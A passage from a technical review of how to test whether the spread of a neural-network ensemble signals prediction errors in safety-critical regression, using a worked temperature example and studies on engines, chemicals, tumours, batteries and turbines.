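| 4 | 603 | 606 | +3 | 5 | +0.55 |
| 5 | 590 | 584 | −6 | 6 | −0.91 |
| 6 | 620 | 632 | +12 | 7 | +1.56 |
| 7 | 641 | 636 | −5 | 8 | −0.57 |
| 8 | 598 | 606 | +8 | 9 | +0.81 |
| 9 | 629 | 627 | −2 | 10 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 655 | 640 | −15 | 12 | −1.14 |

Cases 3, 6 and 10 are beyond the tolerance. The mean error is only 0.1 °C, so the ensemble has practically no overall bias.

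### Ranking

The usual measure of ranking is a correlation between the spread $s_i$ and the absolute error $|e_i|$. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(|e_i|-\overline{|e|})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i (|e_i|-\overline{|e|})^2}}.$$

Spearman's correlation replaces each value by its rank, meaning its position in the list from smallest to largest. If there are no ties, it reduces to

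$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a case's rank by spread and its rank by absolute error. In the table, $r$ is 0.47 and $\rho$ is 0.43. Case 9 does the most damage to $\rho$, because it has the second-largest spread and the second-smallest error. It contributes 49 to a sum of squared differences of 94.

A correlation of 0.47 looks mediocre, yet a flawless spread would do no better on average. Suppose each error came from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was exactly the spread. A spread of 10 °C would then mean errors scattered around zero, and about one in six of them would be smaller than 2 °C. To find the correlation, write the absolute error as $s|z|$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $s$. The mean of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798, and its variance is $1-2/\pi$, or 0.363. The covariance of spread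 and absolute error is therefore 0.798 times the variance of the spread. The variance of the absolute error is the variance of the spread plus 0.363 times the square of the mean spread. Let $k$ be the spread's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the cases divided by its mean. Then

$$\text{corr}(s,|e|) = \frac{0.798\,k}{\sqrt{0.363+k^2}}.$$

The formula gives a correlation of 0.31 for $k = 0.25$, 0.51 for $k = 0.5$ and 0.68 for $k = 1$, and the correlation never exceeds 0.798. If the spread is the same for every case, the correlation is zero, even if that spread is accurate. In the table, $k$ is 0.46, for which the formula gives 0.48, so the observed 0.47 is about what perfect calibration would produce.

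In weather forecasting, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) pointed out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error, and that spread is likely to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, give an upper limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) for this correlation and report that correlations in real forecasts generally stay below 0.6 or 0.7.

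Machine learning researchers have been slow to recognise that a correlation between predicted uncertainty and error means little without the range of the uncertainties. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) report in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* that one group of chemists obtained correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called their uncertainty a useful proxy for error, while another obtained 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking. In their own simulations with perfectly calibrated uncertainties, the Spearman correlation was 0.55 when the uncertainties ranged from almost zero upwards, but only 0.31 when the largest was three times the smallest.

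They propose a fairer reference that is easy to compute. For each test case, they draw a random error from a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation. They then compute Spearman's correlation for these simulated errors and repeat the process about 1,000 times. The average is the value to expect if the uncertainties are right. For a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on 100,000 molecules, the observed correlation was 0.13 and the simulated one was 0.20. The forest's uncertainties fell short, but by much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

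#### Sparsification

Another way to test ranking is to remove cases one at a time, from highest spread to lowest, and check whether the mean absolute error of the remaining cases falls. Plotting that error after each removal gives the sparsification curve. The best possible curve comes from an oracle, which removes cases in order of their actual errors, largest first.

| Cases removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
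|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spread first (°C) | 6.70 | 6.25 | 6.17 | 4.75 | 2.50 |
| Largest error first, the oracle (°C) | 6.70 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Random order, on average (°C) | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 |

The area under the sparsification error, or AUSE, is the average gap between the curve for the spread and the oracle's curve. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, gave it a formal definition, which divides the gap by the mean absolute error (MAE) of the full test set:

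$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{spread}}(\alpha)-\text{MAE}_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)}{\text{MAE}(0)}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of cases removed. With all ten steps, the table gives an AUSE of 0.21. A random order would average 0.48, and the oracle scores zero by definition. Some publications skip the division, which makes a model with small errors look better at ranking than it is. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) therefore uses the normalised version to compare conditions.

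The AUSE has an advantage over Spearman's correlation because it penalises a misranked large error more heavily, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes, and large errors matter most for safety. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman's correlation at all, partly because it was near zero on their large test sets even when they used the true distribution. That result is hard to accept, because the formula above predicts a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 for their data set with varying noise.

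Their experiments are more convincing on the limits of the AUSE. In one data set, each target lay on one of two curves, chosen at random. The ensemble predicted the average of the two, so most of its predictions were far from both curves. Yet its AUSE was 0.007, almost perfect, because both its predicted uncertainty and its errors grew with the distance between the curves. In another data set, the noise was the same everywhere. Even the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59 there, no better than a random ranking, because a constant uncertainty gives no way to rank the cases.

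Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, objects to the oracle for the same reason. The spread would have to predict the size of each individual error to match it, whereas a standard deviation describes only their typical size. He replaces the oracle with a curve computed from simulated errors, much like the simulated correlation of Rasmussen and colleagues. Because his simulated errors are in the units of the predicted quantity, comparing this curve with the one from the actual errors also tests whether the uncertainties have the right size.

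### Size

A natural way to test size is to divide the typical error by the typical spread, but with few members the answer needs a small correction. The correction follows from assuming that the true value behaves like the prediction of one more member. It would then scatter around the limit $\mu_\infty$ with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the M members, while the ensemble mean scatters around the same limit with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The error is the difference between the two, so its expected square is

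$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{y})^2\right] = \sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \sigma^2\,\frac{M+1}{M}.$$

The squared spread, with its divisor of M − 1, estimates $\sigma^2$ without bias. The error-to-spread ratio is therefore

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means the spread has the right size on average, and an $R$ of 2 means errors are typically twice as large as the spread implies. For the table, the root-mean-square error is 8.03 °C, the root-mean-square spread is 7.27 °C and the correction for five members is 1.095, so $R$ is 1.01. Weather forecasters often publish the inverse. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, calls it the spread/skill ratio and uses the same correction. A spread/skill ratio below 1 in that paper means the spread is too small.

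The spreads have to be squared before averaging. The plain average of the ten spreads is 6.6 °C, and using it would raise $R$ to 1.11. Gallant and Wilson warn that averaging standard deviations understates the spread whenever it varies from case to case.

The correction assumes that the truth is like one more ensemble member. This suits weather forecasts, where the members and the truth are all possible states of the atmosphere, but it is less natural for neural networks, because nothing makes the truth resemble another trained network. With the expected squared error from section 2, $b^2+\sigma^2/M$, the ratio is 1 only if $b^2=\sigma^2$, so an ensemble can get a perfect score despite a substantial shared error. With no shared error, five members would have a ratio of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. Gallant and Wilson expect a ratio of 1 from ten members when the shared error is zero and no noise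 remains, but it would be 0.30.

#### Noise and bias in the ratio

Measurement noise raises the ratio because it adds to the errors but leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose the true temperatures in the table came from a thermometer whose independent error had a standard deviation of 6 °C. The expected mean squared error would rise by 36, from 64.5 to 100.5, and the ratio would rise from 1.01 to about 1.26. If builders know how large the measurement error is, they can subtract its variance from the mean squared error, an adjustment that *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes for weather observations. The subtraction makes sense if the application depends on the actual temperature. If it depends on the displayed reading, the noise is part of the error the user will face and should be counted in the spread instead.

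Often nobody knows the noise well enough to apply either correction. Gallant and Wilson therefore put little weight on the absolute value of the ratio in their river data and look at how it changes between low and high flows. This works as long as the noise does not change much, but they acknowledge that flow measurements become less reliable in floods.

Bias raises the ratio too. If every true temperature in the table were 10 °C higher, $R$ would be 1.62. Gallant and Wilson first subtract each group's mean error and report it separately, so under their method the shifted table would score as well as the original. The subtraction helps a builder diagnose problems in an ensemble, but a safety test should leave the bias in because a user who acts on the predictions is exposed to the whole error.

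#### Intervals and their coverage

The standardised error expresses each error as a multiple of the size that the spread implies:

$$z_i = \frac{e_i}{s_i\sqrt{(M+1)/M}}.$$

If the errors are normal, a 95% prediction interval consists of all values with a standardised error between −1.96 and 1.96. For case 3, it runs from 603.4 to 620.6 °C, which misses the true value of 623 °C. Coverage is the share of true values inside their intervals:

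$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{|z_i|\le q\},$$

where $q$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Repeating the count for several intervals gives the calibration curve, which plots observed against stated coverage.

| Stated coverage | $q$ | Cases inside | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
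| 68% | 1.00 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

With only ten cases, chance alone could easily produce these gaps. Some researchers summarize the curve in one number by taking the area between it and the diagonal (the miscalibration area), and others use a weighted sum of the squared gaps (the calibration error).

Another summary is the variance of the standardised errors. Pernot tests whether it equals 1, which doesn't require assuming a normal distribution. With small ensembles, however, 1 is the wrong target, because each error is divided by a spread that is itself a rough estimate. If the true value were another draw from the same normal distribution as the members' predictions, the variance would be 2 for five members, 1.29 for ten and 1.12 for 20. The nominal 95% intervals of a five-member ensemble would then contain only 88% of the true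 values. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the multiplier from Student's t distribution, would restore the 95%.

If the builder divided every spread in the table by ten, the ranking measures would not change, because the cases would stay in the same order. Spearman's correlation would still be 0.43 and the AUSE 0.21. But every standardised error would be ten times as large. Only case 9, at −1.83, would remain inside its 95% interval, so coverage would fall from 90% to 10%, and the error-to-spread ratio would rise from 1.01 to 10.1. Gallant and Wilson found a milder version of this problem in rivers, where the spread ranked the errors well but was several times too small.

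#### Right on average, wrong where it counts

The ratio of error to spread is 1.30 in the five cases with the lowest spreads and 0.94 in the other five, which shows that a good average can hide errors in opposite directions. The spread is too small in the cases where a user would trust the prediction, and slightly too large in those the user would check anyway.

Five cases per group are too few to establish a pattern, but the same one occurs in real data. For the random forest trained on 100,000 molecules, Rasmussen and colleagues found a miscalibration area of 0.00, which suggests perfect calibration. They then sorted the test cases by stated uncertainty, divided them into groups and compared each group's typical error with its typical uncertainty. With perfect calibration, the points would follow a line through zero with a slope of 1. The actual line had a slope of 0.67 and an intercept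 of 0.26, so low uncertainties understated the error and high ones overstated it. They recommend this comparison over every other measure they examined. Pernot reports a similar case in materials data. After recalibration, the standardised errors had a variance of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but the half of the data with the smallest uncertainties showed large deviations.

In small ensembles, some of the tendency for errors to rise too slowly with the spread is due to chance, because the spreads are only rough estimates. Even if all cases had the same true uncertainty, sorting them by spread would create a low group and a high group with the same typical error. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows this in European weather forecasts by treating one ensemble member as the truth, which makes the rest reliable by construction. Errors still rose too slowly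 with the spread. This effect should be corrected for when diagnosing a model but not when deciding which predictions to accept, because the uncorrected figures reflect the real risk of accepting a prediction whose spread is low by chance.

### Accepted predictions

Neither a correlation nor a ratio says how often a prediction with a low spread is wrong by more than the tolerance. To find that out, choose a threshold $c$, keep the test cases with a spread no higher than $c$, and count the failures among them:

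$$F(c) = \frac{\#\{i: s_i\le c,\ |e_i|>\tau\}}{\#\{i: s_i\le c\}}, \qquad W(c) = \max_{i:\,s_i\le c}|e_i|.$$

$F(c)$ is the failure rate of the accepted predictions, which is one minus the probability of a correct prediction defined in section 1. $W(c)$ is the worst accepted error. Both need to appear beside the share of cases accepted, because an ensemble that accepts no cases has no failures. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) calls this share the prediction rate.

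| Threshold | Accepted | Undetected failures | Failure rate | Worst accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 4 °C |
| 4 °C | 3 of 10 | 1 | 33% | 11 °C |
| 6 °C | 5 of 10 | 1 | 20% | 11 °C |
| 8 °C | 7 of 10 | 2 | 29% | 12 °C |
| 12 °C | 10 of 10 | 3 | 30% | 15 °C |

Lowering the threshold from 12 to 6 °C sends five predictions for checking and catches two of the three failures. Lowering it to 4 °C sends two more good predictions for checking but still misses the third failure, case 3, which has an error of 11 °C and a spread of 4 °C. Only a threshold below 4 °C catches case 3, and then eight of the ten predictions need checking.

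The best threshold depends on the costs of a check and an undetected failure. A threshold of 6 °C results in five checks and one undetected failure, while 3 °C results in eight checks and no undetected failures. If a failure costs more than three times as much as a check, 3 °C is the cheapest threshold in the table. In an aircraft engine or a reactor, a failure could cost thousands of times as much as a check, which would justify lowering the threshold until few predictions are accepted without a check or there is no more evidence to guide the choice.

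This third check is needed to establish whether a low spread marks a prediction that is correct to within the tolerance. Good ranking makes it more likely that a useful threshold exists, but it does not guarantee a low failure rate at any threshold. If the spreads are uniformly too large or too small, adjusting the threshold can compensate. For example, if every spread were ten times smaller, a threshold of 0.6 °C would accept the same five cases as 6 °C does now, with the same single failure. Spreads of the wrong size cause harm when someone reads them as margins in degrees and sets the threshold without testing it. With the smaller spreads, a threshold of 6 °C would accept all ten predictions, including all three failures.

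Calibration could replace the count of large errors if low spreads in particular had the right size and very large errors were as rare as in a normal distribution. Under those assumptions, a spread of 4 °C implies a standard deviation of 4.4 °C for the error, and errors would exceed 10 °C in about 2% of cases. An average over the whole test set does not support either assumption.

### How many accepted cases are enough

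At a threshold of 3 °C, the failure rate in the table is 0%, from two cases. Two successes say very little. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent accepted cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ accepted cases fails, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. This approximation is too rough for $n = 2$, where the exact limit is 78%. Supporting a claim of at most 1% takes 300 accepted cases without a failure, and supporting 0.1% takes 3,000. With a single failure, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the 1% claim requires roughly 474 accepted cases instead of 300.

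Only accepted cases count towards $n$. If the threshold accepts 60% of the predictions, a builder who wants 3,000 accepted cases needs about 5,000 test cases with known true values. Collecting these cases may be the hardest part of the process for engines and reactors, where every true value requires a measurement.

The same limit applies to the worst error. After 300 accepted cases, a builder can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of future accepted cases will have an error larger than the largest seen so far. The test doesn't show how much larger those errors might be.

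Independence is also a strong requirement. Three thousand readings from 30 flights are not 3,000 independent cases, because one faulty sensor or unusual route affects every reading from that flight. If failures affect whole flights, a record with no failures amounts to only 30 cases, which supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Gallant and Wilson account for such dependence in their confidence intervals by resampling whole river catchments rather than single days.

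### What a sound test needs

The test cases must play no part in training or in choosing the settings or the threshold. Training errors are usually smaller than errors on new data, and a threshold tuned on the test set may work well there only by chance. With the data in the table, someone could try every threshold, find that 3 °C gives no failures and report a perfect record. Almost any data set allows this, because some threshold will give no failures unless the case with the lowest spread is itself a failure. Gallant and Wilson split their river data by date, with training up to 2005, model selection from 2006 to 2012 and testing from 2013 to 2022. Splitting by date is also closer to real use than splitting at random, which can put neighbouring days in both the training and test sets.

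A good test result applies only to cases like those tested. Gustafsson and colleagues found that methods with good coverage when the test images resembled the training images became highly overconfident on many data sets where the two differed.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide a group with a much higher failure rate. Three failures in 3,000 accepted cases is a rate of 0.1%, but if all three occur among the 300 cases from one engine type, the rate for that type is 1%. The failure rate should therefore be broken down by engine type, operating range and any other factor that might matter, with enough cases in every group. If 3,000 cases without a failure are split evenly among ten engine types, each type has only 300 cases, which gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate.

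When the groups are ranges of temperature or flow, they should be defined by the predicted value, not the true one. A day falls in the highest range of true flows partly because the river rose further than predicted, so that range collects underestimates and the ensemble looks more biased than it is. Gallant and Wilson report both groupings for this reason. The predicted value is also the only one a user has when making a decision.

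Finally, the spread should identify risky cases better than an indicator that requires no extra computation, such as the predicted value. Errors often grow with the quantity being predicted, so the predicted value alone can identify many of the risky cases. Gallant and Wilson use predicted flow for this comparison. Sorting the ten invented cases by predicted temperature gives a Spearman correlation of 0.44 and an AUSE of 0.22, practically the same as the 0.43 and 0.21 for the spread. Yet if a user accepts the five predictions with the lowest temperatures, the worst error is 8 °C, which is within the tolerance, whereas the five with the lowest spreads include the 11 °C error of case 3. The comparison is fair only if both rules accept the same number of cases, as they do here. If the data allow it, the builder can also check whether, among cases with similar predicted temperatures, those with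 lower spreads still have fewer failures.

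## Results when test cases resemble the training data

Low spread among an ensemble's predictions should be most likely to indicate a correct prediction when test cases resemble the training data. Training has already pulled the members towards the truth on such cases, so large shared errors should be rarer, and more of the remaining error should vary between members and therefore show up in the spread.

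Results are generally encouraging. *probly* (2026) compares many ways of estimating uncertainty on three tasks: choosing which predictions to accept, recognising unfamiliar inputs, and choosing which new examples to label. No method is always best, but deep ensembles are consistently among the best. *Few-Shot Ensemble Learning for Catalysis and Application to Trimetallics for Oxygen Reduction* (2026) studies fuel-cell catalysts with an ensemble of models from separate earlier studies, which are more likely to differ than copies of one network trained with different seeds. Predictions with larger spreads tended to be less accurate, so the spreads were useful for ranking, and the intervals contained close to the stated share of true values, so their size was about right.

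### Remaining life of aircraft engines

The workshop paper *Estimating Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Deep Learning Models* (2022) makes the much bolder claim that an ensemble that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines is "only confident when the prediction error is low". A second workshop paper, *Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Ensembles for Safety-Critical Predictive Models* (Deb, Benetos and Torr, 2023), repeats the claim and gives its basis.

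Deb and colleagues used data from a NASA simulator that runs engines until they fail. The networks read 25 inputs, mostly sensor values, over 30 successive cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight) and predict how many cycles the engine has left. Each ensemble has three LSTMs, which are trained on the negative log-likelihood to output a mean and a standard deviation. They kept 10% of the training data for validation and tested on the separate test files. They report one set of averages for each of four simulated fleets, sorted here by error.

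| Fleet | Engines | Typical error (cycles) | Between-member standard deviation | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 42.5 |
| FD003 | 100 | 33.2 | 51.8 | 74.5 |
| FD002 | 260 | 39.7 | 33.4 | 63.6 |
| FD004 | 249 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 |

The claim rests on these four rows and a plot of one fleet's predictions. Deb and colleagues point to FD002, where both the error and the total uncertainty are high. But FD003 has the highest total uncertainty and the second-lowest error, and FD002 has the lowest spread and the second-highest error. Across the four fleets, the Spearman correlation between error and total uncertainty is 0.2, and between error and spread it is zero. Four fleets are too few to confirm or rule out a relationship. Even a perfect correlation across fleets would not show whether the engines with low spreads within a fleet have small errors.

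All four reported uncertainty totals are also smaller than their components allow. For FD001, the predicted noise averages 41.5 cycles and the spread 35.2, which should combine to at least 54, but the reported total is 42.5. When Deb and colleagues tried four members instead of three on FD004, the error rose slightly, from 41.9 to 44.2 cycles, but the total uncertainty jumped from 58 to 274. They then chose the three-member version because it did best on FD004, and reported that same result for the fleet.

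The engine papers do not test how well uncertainty ranks predictions by error where it matters, and they do not examine accepted predictions. The total uncertainty is 1.4 to 2.2 times the typical error, so it overestimates the error, which is safer than underestimating it.

Later work on the same data is more accurate. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (Hossain, 2026) combines four architectures and reports typical errors of 10.0 cycles on FD001 and 8.6 on FD003. The results aren't fully comparable, because the published fit statistics imply that the true lifetimes varied less in Hossain's test (a standard deviation of about 31 cycles on FD001, against 45 for Deb and colleagues). Even so, the share of variance explained rose from 53% to 90%.

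Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, reports the coverage figures that the earlier papers lack. The 95% intervals from a network that predicts its own variance contained 93.5% to 95.2% of the true values. The intervals were therefore about the right width, but that width came from a learned noise estimate, not from disagreement between ensemble members.

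### Tumour cells and toxic compounds

Two studies in biology and chemistry compare spread and error case by case. In *Prediction of radiosensitivity and radiocurability using a novel supervised artificial neural network*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2022) used genetic data to predict what fraction of a tumour's cells survive a radiation dose of 2 gray. They worked with 82 tumour cell lines from one collection and 71 from another. For each collection they trained five networks, which differed only in their starting weights and had no variance output. The correlation between spread and error was 0.402 for the 82 cell lines and 0.626 for the 71.

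These results are respectable, since even a perfectly calibrated spread cannot do better than about 0.8. They are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.20 to 0.57 and 0.46 to 0.75.

A more serious flaw is that the test took its errors and spreads from different networks. The errors came from fivefold cross-validation, so those networks had not trained on the cell line in question. The spreads came from five networks trained on the whole collection, including that cell line. A doctor with a new tumour would have only the spread of networks that had not trained on it. Zeng and colleagues did not measure that spread, which might rank the errors better or worse.

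The spread understated the size of the errors. In the larger collection it ranged from 0.0094 to 0.085, while the typical error in cross-validation was 0.159. That error is 1.9 times even the largest spread, or 1.7 times after the correction for five members. For the smaller collection, the paper gives a maximum spread of 0.748, which is impossible because the networks' outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of five such numbers cannot exceed 0.55. Perhaps the true figure is 0.0748. Zeng and colleagues set no threshold for accepting predictions, so their study has no accepted predictions to check.

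Pan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a cleaner test in *Enhancing Transthyretin Binding Affinity Prediction with a Consensus Model*. They took part in the Tox24 challenge, a competition to predict how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormone. Measured values run from about −45% to 111%, and they count a compound as active at 50% or above. Their ensemble has 75 members, 25 from each of three architectures that use different information about the molecule. They trained the members on about 1,200 compounds, using repeated fivefold cross-validation, and tested them on 300 others that the organisers had originally kept secret. The test compounds resemble the training compounds in structure and general properties.

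The root-mean-square error on all 300 compounds was 20.6 points. When Pan and colleagues kept only the compounds with a spread below a set threshold, the error fell as they lowered the threshold. At a threshold of 15, more than 80% of the compounds remained, with a root-mean-square error below 20. For individual compounds, however, the correlation between spread and error was only 0.28.

The drop in error from 20.6 to just under 20 is small, and one compound could account for most of it. The ensemble's prediction for mercury(II) chloride was off by 84.7 points, and removing that compound alone would lower the error on the whole test set to 20.0. Pan and colleagues suggest that such rare structures may also have weakened the correlation.

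Another likely reason for the weak correlation is that the three architectures fail on the same compounds. In the original challenge models, the correlations between their absolute errors ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. The highest was between two architectures that overlap, because one uses the other to encode the molecule. Noise in the laboratory measurements probably contributes to the weak correlation as well.

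Tox24 therefore passes on ranking, but only weakly. Unlike the engine and tumour studies, it also reports the errors that remain after applying a threshold. This comes close to the check on accepted predictions, but it gives a root-mean-square error rather than a failure rate. If the errors were roughly normal, a value near 20 would mean that about three in ten accepted predictions miss by more than 20 points, which is a lot on a scale where 50 separates active from inactive compounds.

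### Disagreement against simpler scores

Some of the evidence for ensembles comes from uncertainty scores that include predicted noise as well as disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) evaluates the two separately in a test of which predictions to accept, averaged over several regression data sets. Measures of disagreement alone scored about 0.40 (lower is better), measures of predicted noise between 0.33 and 0.36, and measures of total uncertainty about 0.32. An ensemble whose members don't output a variance can therefore lack the part of the uncertainty that ranks errors best.

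A medical study found a similar result, although for classification rather than regression. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) measures the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds. This was 4.5% when the researchers accepted the scans with the least disagreement, and 3.1% when they instead accepted those with the highest predicted probability for the chosen class, which can be calculated without measuring disagreement. The difference remained when they resampled the cases.

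Variance in any form is also less reliable when a case has two likely outcomes that are far apart. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) tested this on artificial data with ensembles of ten networks. Selecting predictions with a score based on how tightly the predicted probability concentrates around its peaks gave better results than selecting them by variance, and did no worse on the other data sets.

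### Needless doubt

So far the worry has been a spread that is too small. An ensemble can also doubt predictions that are perfectly good, and Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, prove that the standard recipe pushes it in that direction. Their proof concerns members with a variance output. It starts from the gap between the squared error and the stated variance:

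$$DC(\mu,\sigma) = (y-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2.$$

If the gap averages zero over many cases, the predicted variance is the right size on average. If the average gap is negative, the model is underconfident.

Let $V$ be the between-member variance, with divisor M. Combining the members changes both parts of the gap. By the ambiguity decomposition, the squared error of the ensemble mean is the members' average squared error minus $V$. By the mixture formula, the ensemble's stated variance is the members' average stated variance plus $V$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

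$$DC_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} DC(\mu_m,\sigma_m) - 2V.$$

Averaging reduces the squared error by $V$, while the recipe adds $V$ to the predicted variance, which explains the factor of two. Suppose each of five members predicts a variance of 36, their squared errors also average 36, and $V$ is 10, as in the temperature example. The ensemble's squared error is then 26, but its predicted variance is 46. Its predicted standard deviation is therefore 6.8 °C, while its root-mean-square error is 5.1 °C. The equation applies to each output separately, so it holds for any number of outputs.

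The harm from this extra variance depends on the ensemble members. It is unnecessary if they are already calibrated, but single networks are often overconfident on new data, and in that case the extra variance is a useful correction that may still be too small.

Yang and Yee tested the effect with networks that predict six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile from five flow conditions. They used 9,800 points from a simple simulation, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The points form a regular grid, so nearly every test point has close neighbours in the training data. After training, they found the scaling constant that best corrected the ensemble's predicted standard deviations on the validation data. A constant below 1 means the ensemble was underconfident.

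| Members | Best constant, averaged over the six outputs | Stated uncertainty too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 7.4 |

The direction of the change agrees with the proof, but its size is hard to explain. Accuracy hardly differed between the four ensembles. If the members are alike, $V$ averages half its limiting value with two members and 15/16 of it with 16, so going from two to 16 would make the stated standard deviation at most 37% larger. The table implies nearly a sixfold change. Chance agreement may explain some of it, because two members will sometimes nearly coincide far from the truth, which raises the constant for the smallest ensemble. A single badly trained member could also inflate the spread considerably. Among 16 members, it can raise the spread by about a quarter of its own deviation while shifting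 the mean by only a sixteenth.

In the missile study, the ensembles' stated uncertainty does not match the size of their errors, except perhaps for the two-model ensemble. The study does not show whether predictions with higher stated uncertainty tend to have larger errors, because one of its two calibration measures averages over the whole test set and the other, as the paper describes it, sorts cases by their true value instead of their stated uncertainty. The study also does not examine the predictions that would be accepted based on their uncertainty.

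Stated uncertainty can also be too large when ensemble disagreement contributes little to it. *MARS* (2026) predicts how many charging cycles a battery has left, and most of its stated variance comes from the physical part of the model. On one NASA data set, its 95% intervals contained every true value but were up to 145 cycles wide. The average error was 5.2 cycles early in the battery's life and 2.0 near the end. If errors averaging 5.2 cycles were normally distributed, intervals about 25 cycles wide would have been enough for 95% coverage. An engineer who trusted the wider intervals would replace batteries long before they wore out, which wastes money but is rarely dangerous.

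Large disagreement between ensemble members can be a useful warning. *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (2026) used dropout in one configuration because separately trained networks varied too much for a stable ensemble estimate. The resulting uncertainty was below one percentage point, but it measured how sensitive the predictions were to switching off nodes. It did not include the variation between training runs, so it could be low even when retraining would give a substantially different prediction.

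### Squared error against likelihood in a wind turbine

When measurements are noisy, leaving out the noise usually matters more than the double counting in Yang and Yee's proof. *Uncertainty Informed Anomaly Scores with Deep Learning* (Zgraggen, Pizza and Goren Huber, 2022) compares two ensembles on four years of data from a real wind turbine. Both predict the temperature of a gearbox bearing from wind speed, air temperature, power output and rotation speed. If the bearing runs much hotter than predicted, it may be faulty.

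Each ensemble has 30 convolutional networks, which detect short patterns in a series of measurements. Zgraggen and colleagues trained one ensemble on squared error and used the spread of its members' predictions as the uncertainty. They trained the other on the negative log-likelihood, and each of its members outputs a mean and a variance. For this second ensemble, they drew one random value from each member's predicted distribution and took the standard deviation of the 30 values, which reflects both noise and disagreement between members.

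With a year of fault-free training data and a year of fault-free test data, the calibration error was 0.31 for the ensemble trained with squared error and 0.01 for the one trained with likelihood. The squared-error ensemble, which used only the spread of its members' predictions, was badly overconfident, and the true temperature often fell outside its 95% band. The likelihood ensemble was slightly underconfident, as Yang and Yee's proof would suggest for well-calibrated members. When the networks were trained on only three summer months and tested on winter data, the calibration errors were 0.33 and 0.06, respectively.

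The comparison strongly supports including a noise term. It is weaker evidence about disagreement, because the two ensembles differ in both their training and what their uncertainty includes. The likelihood ensemble's uncertainties are about the right size. On ranking, Zgraggen and colleagues plot a few days in which the uncertainty rises and falls with the error. These plots suggest that the uncertainty ranks errors correctly, but confirming it would take a count over the whole year. They do not report how often a prediction with low uncertainty was badly wrong. They also designed their method for a different use, in which it scores every reading and rejects none.

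### What a correlation leaves open

For test cases that resemble the training data, these results justify using the ensemble's spread, preferably together with a noise estimate, to decide which predictions to check first. They do not show that the remaining predictions can go unchecked.

Two hypothetical ensembles each make 100 predictions of gas temperature. Half the predictions have a spread of 2 °C and the other half 10 °C. Every prediction misses by either 4 °C or 16 °C, and the tolerance is 10 °C.

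| Ensemble | Failures among the 50 low-spread predictions | Failures among the 50 high-spread predictions | Correlation of spread and absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 0.58 |
| B | 5 | 33 | 0.58 |

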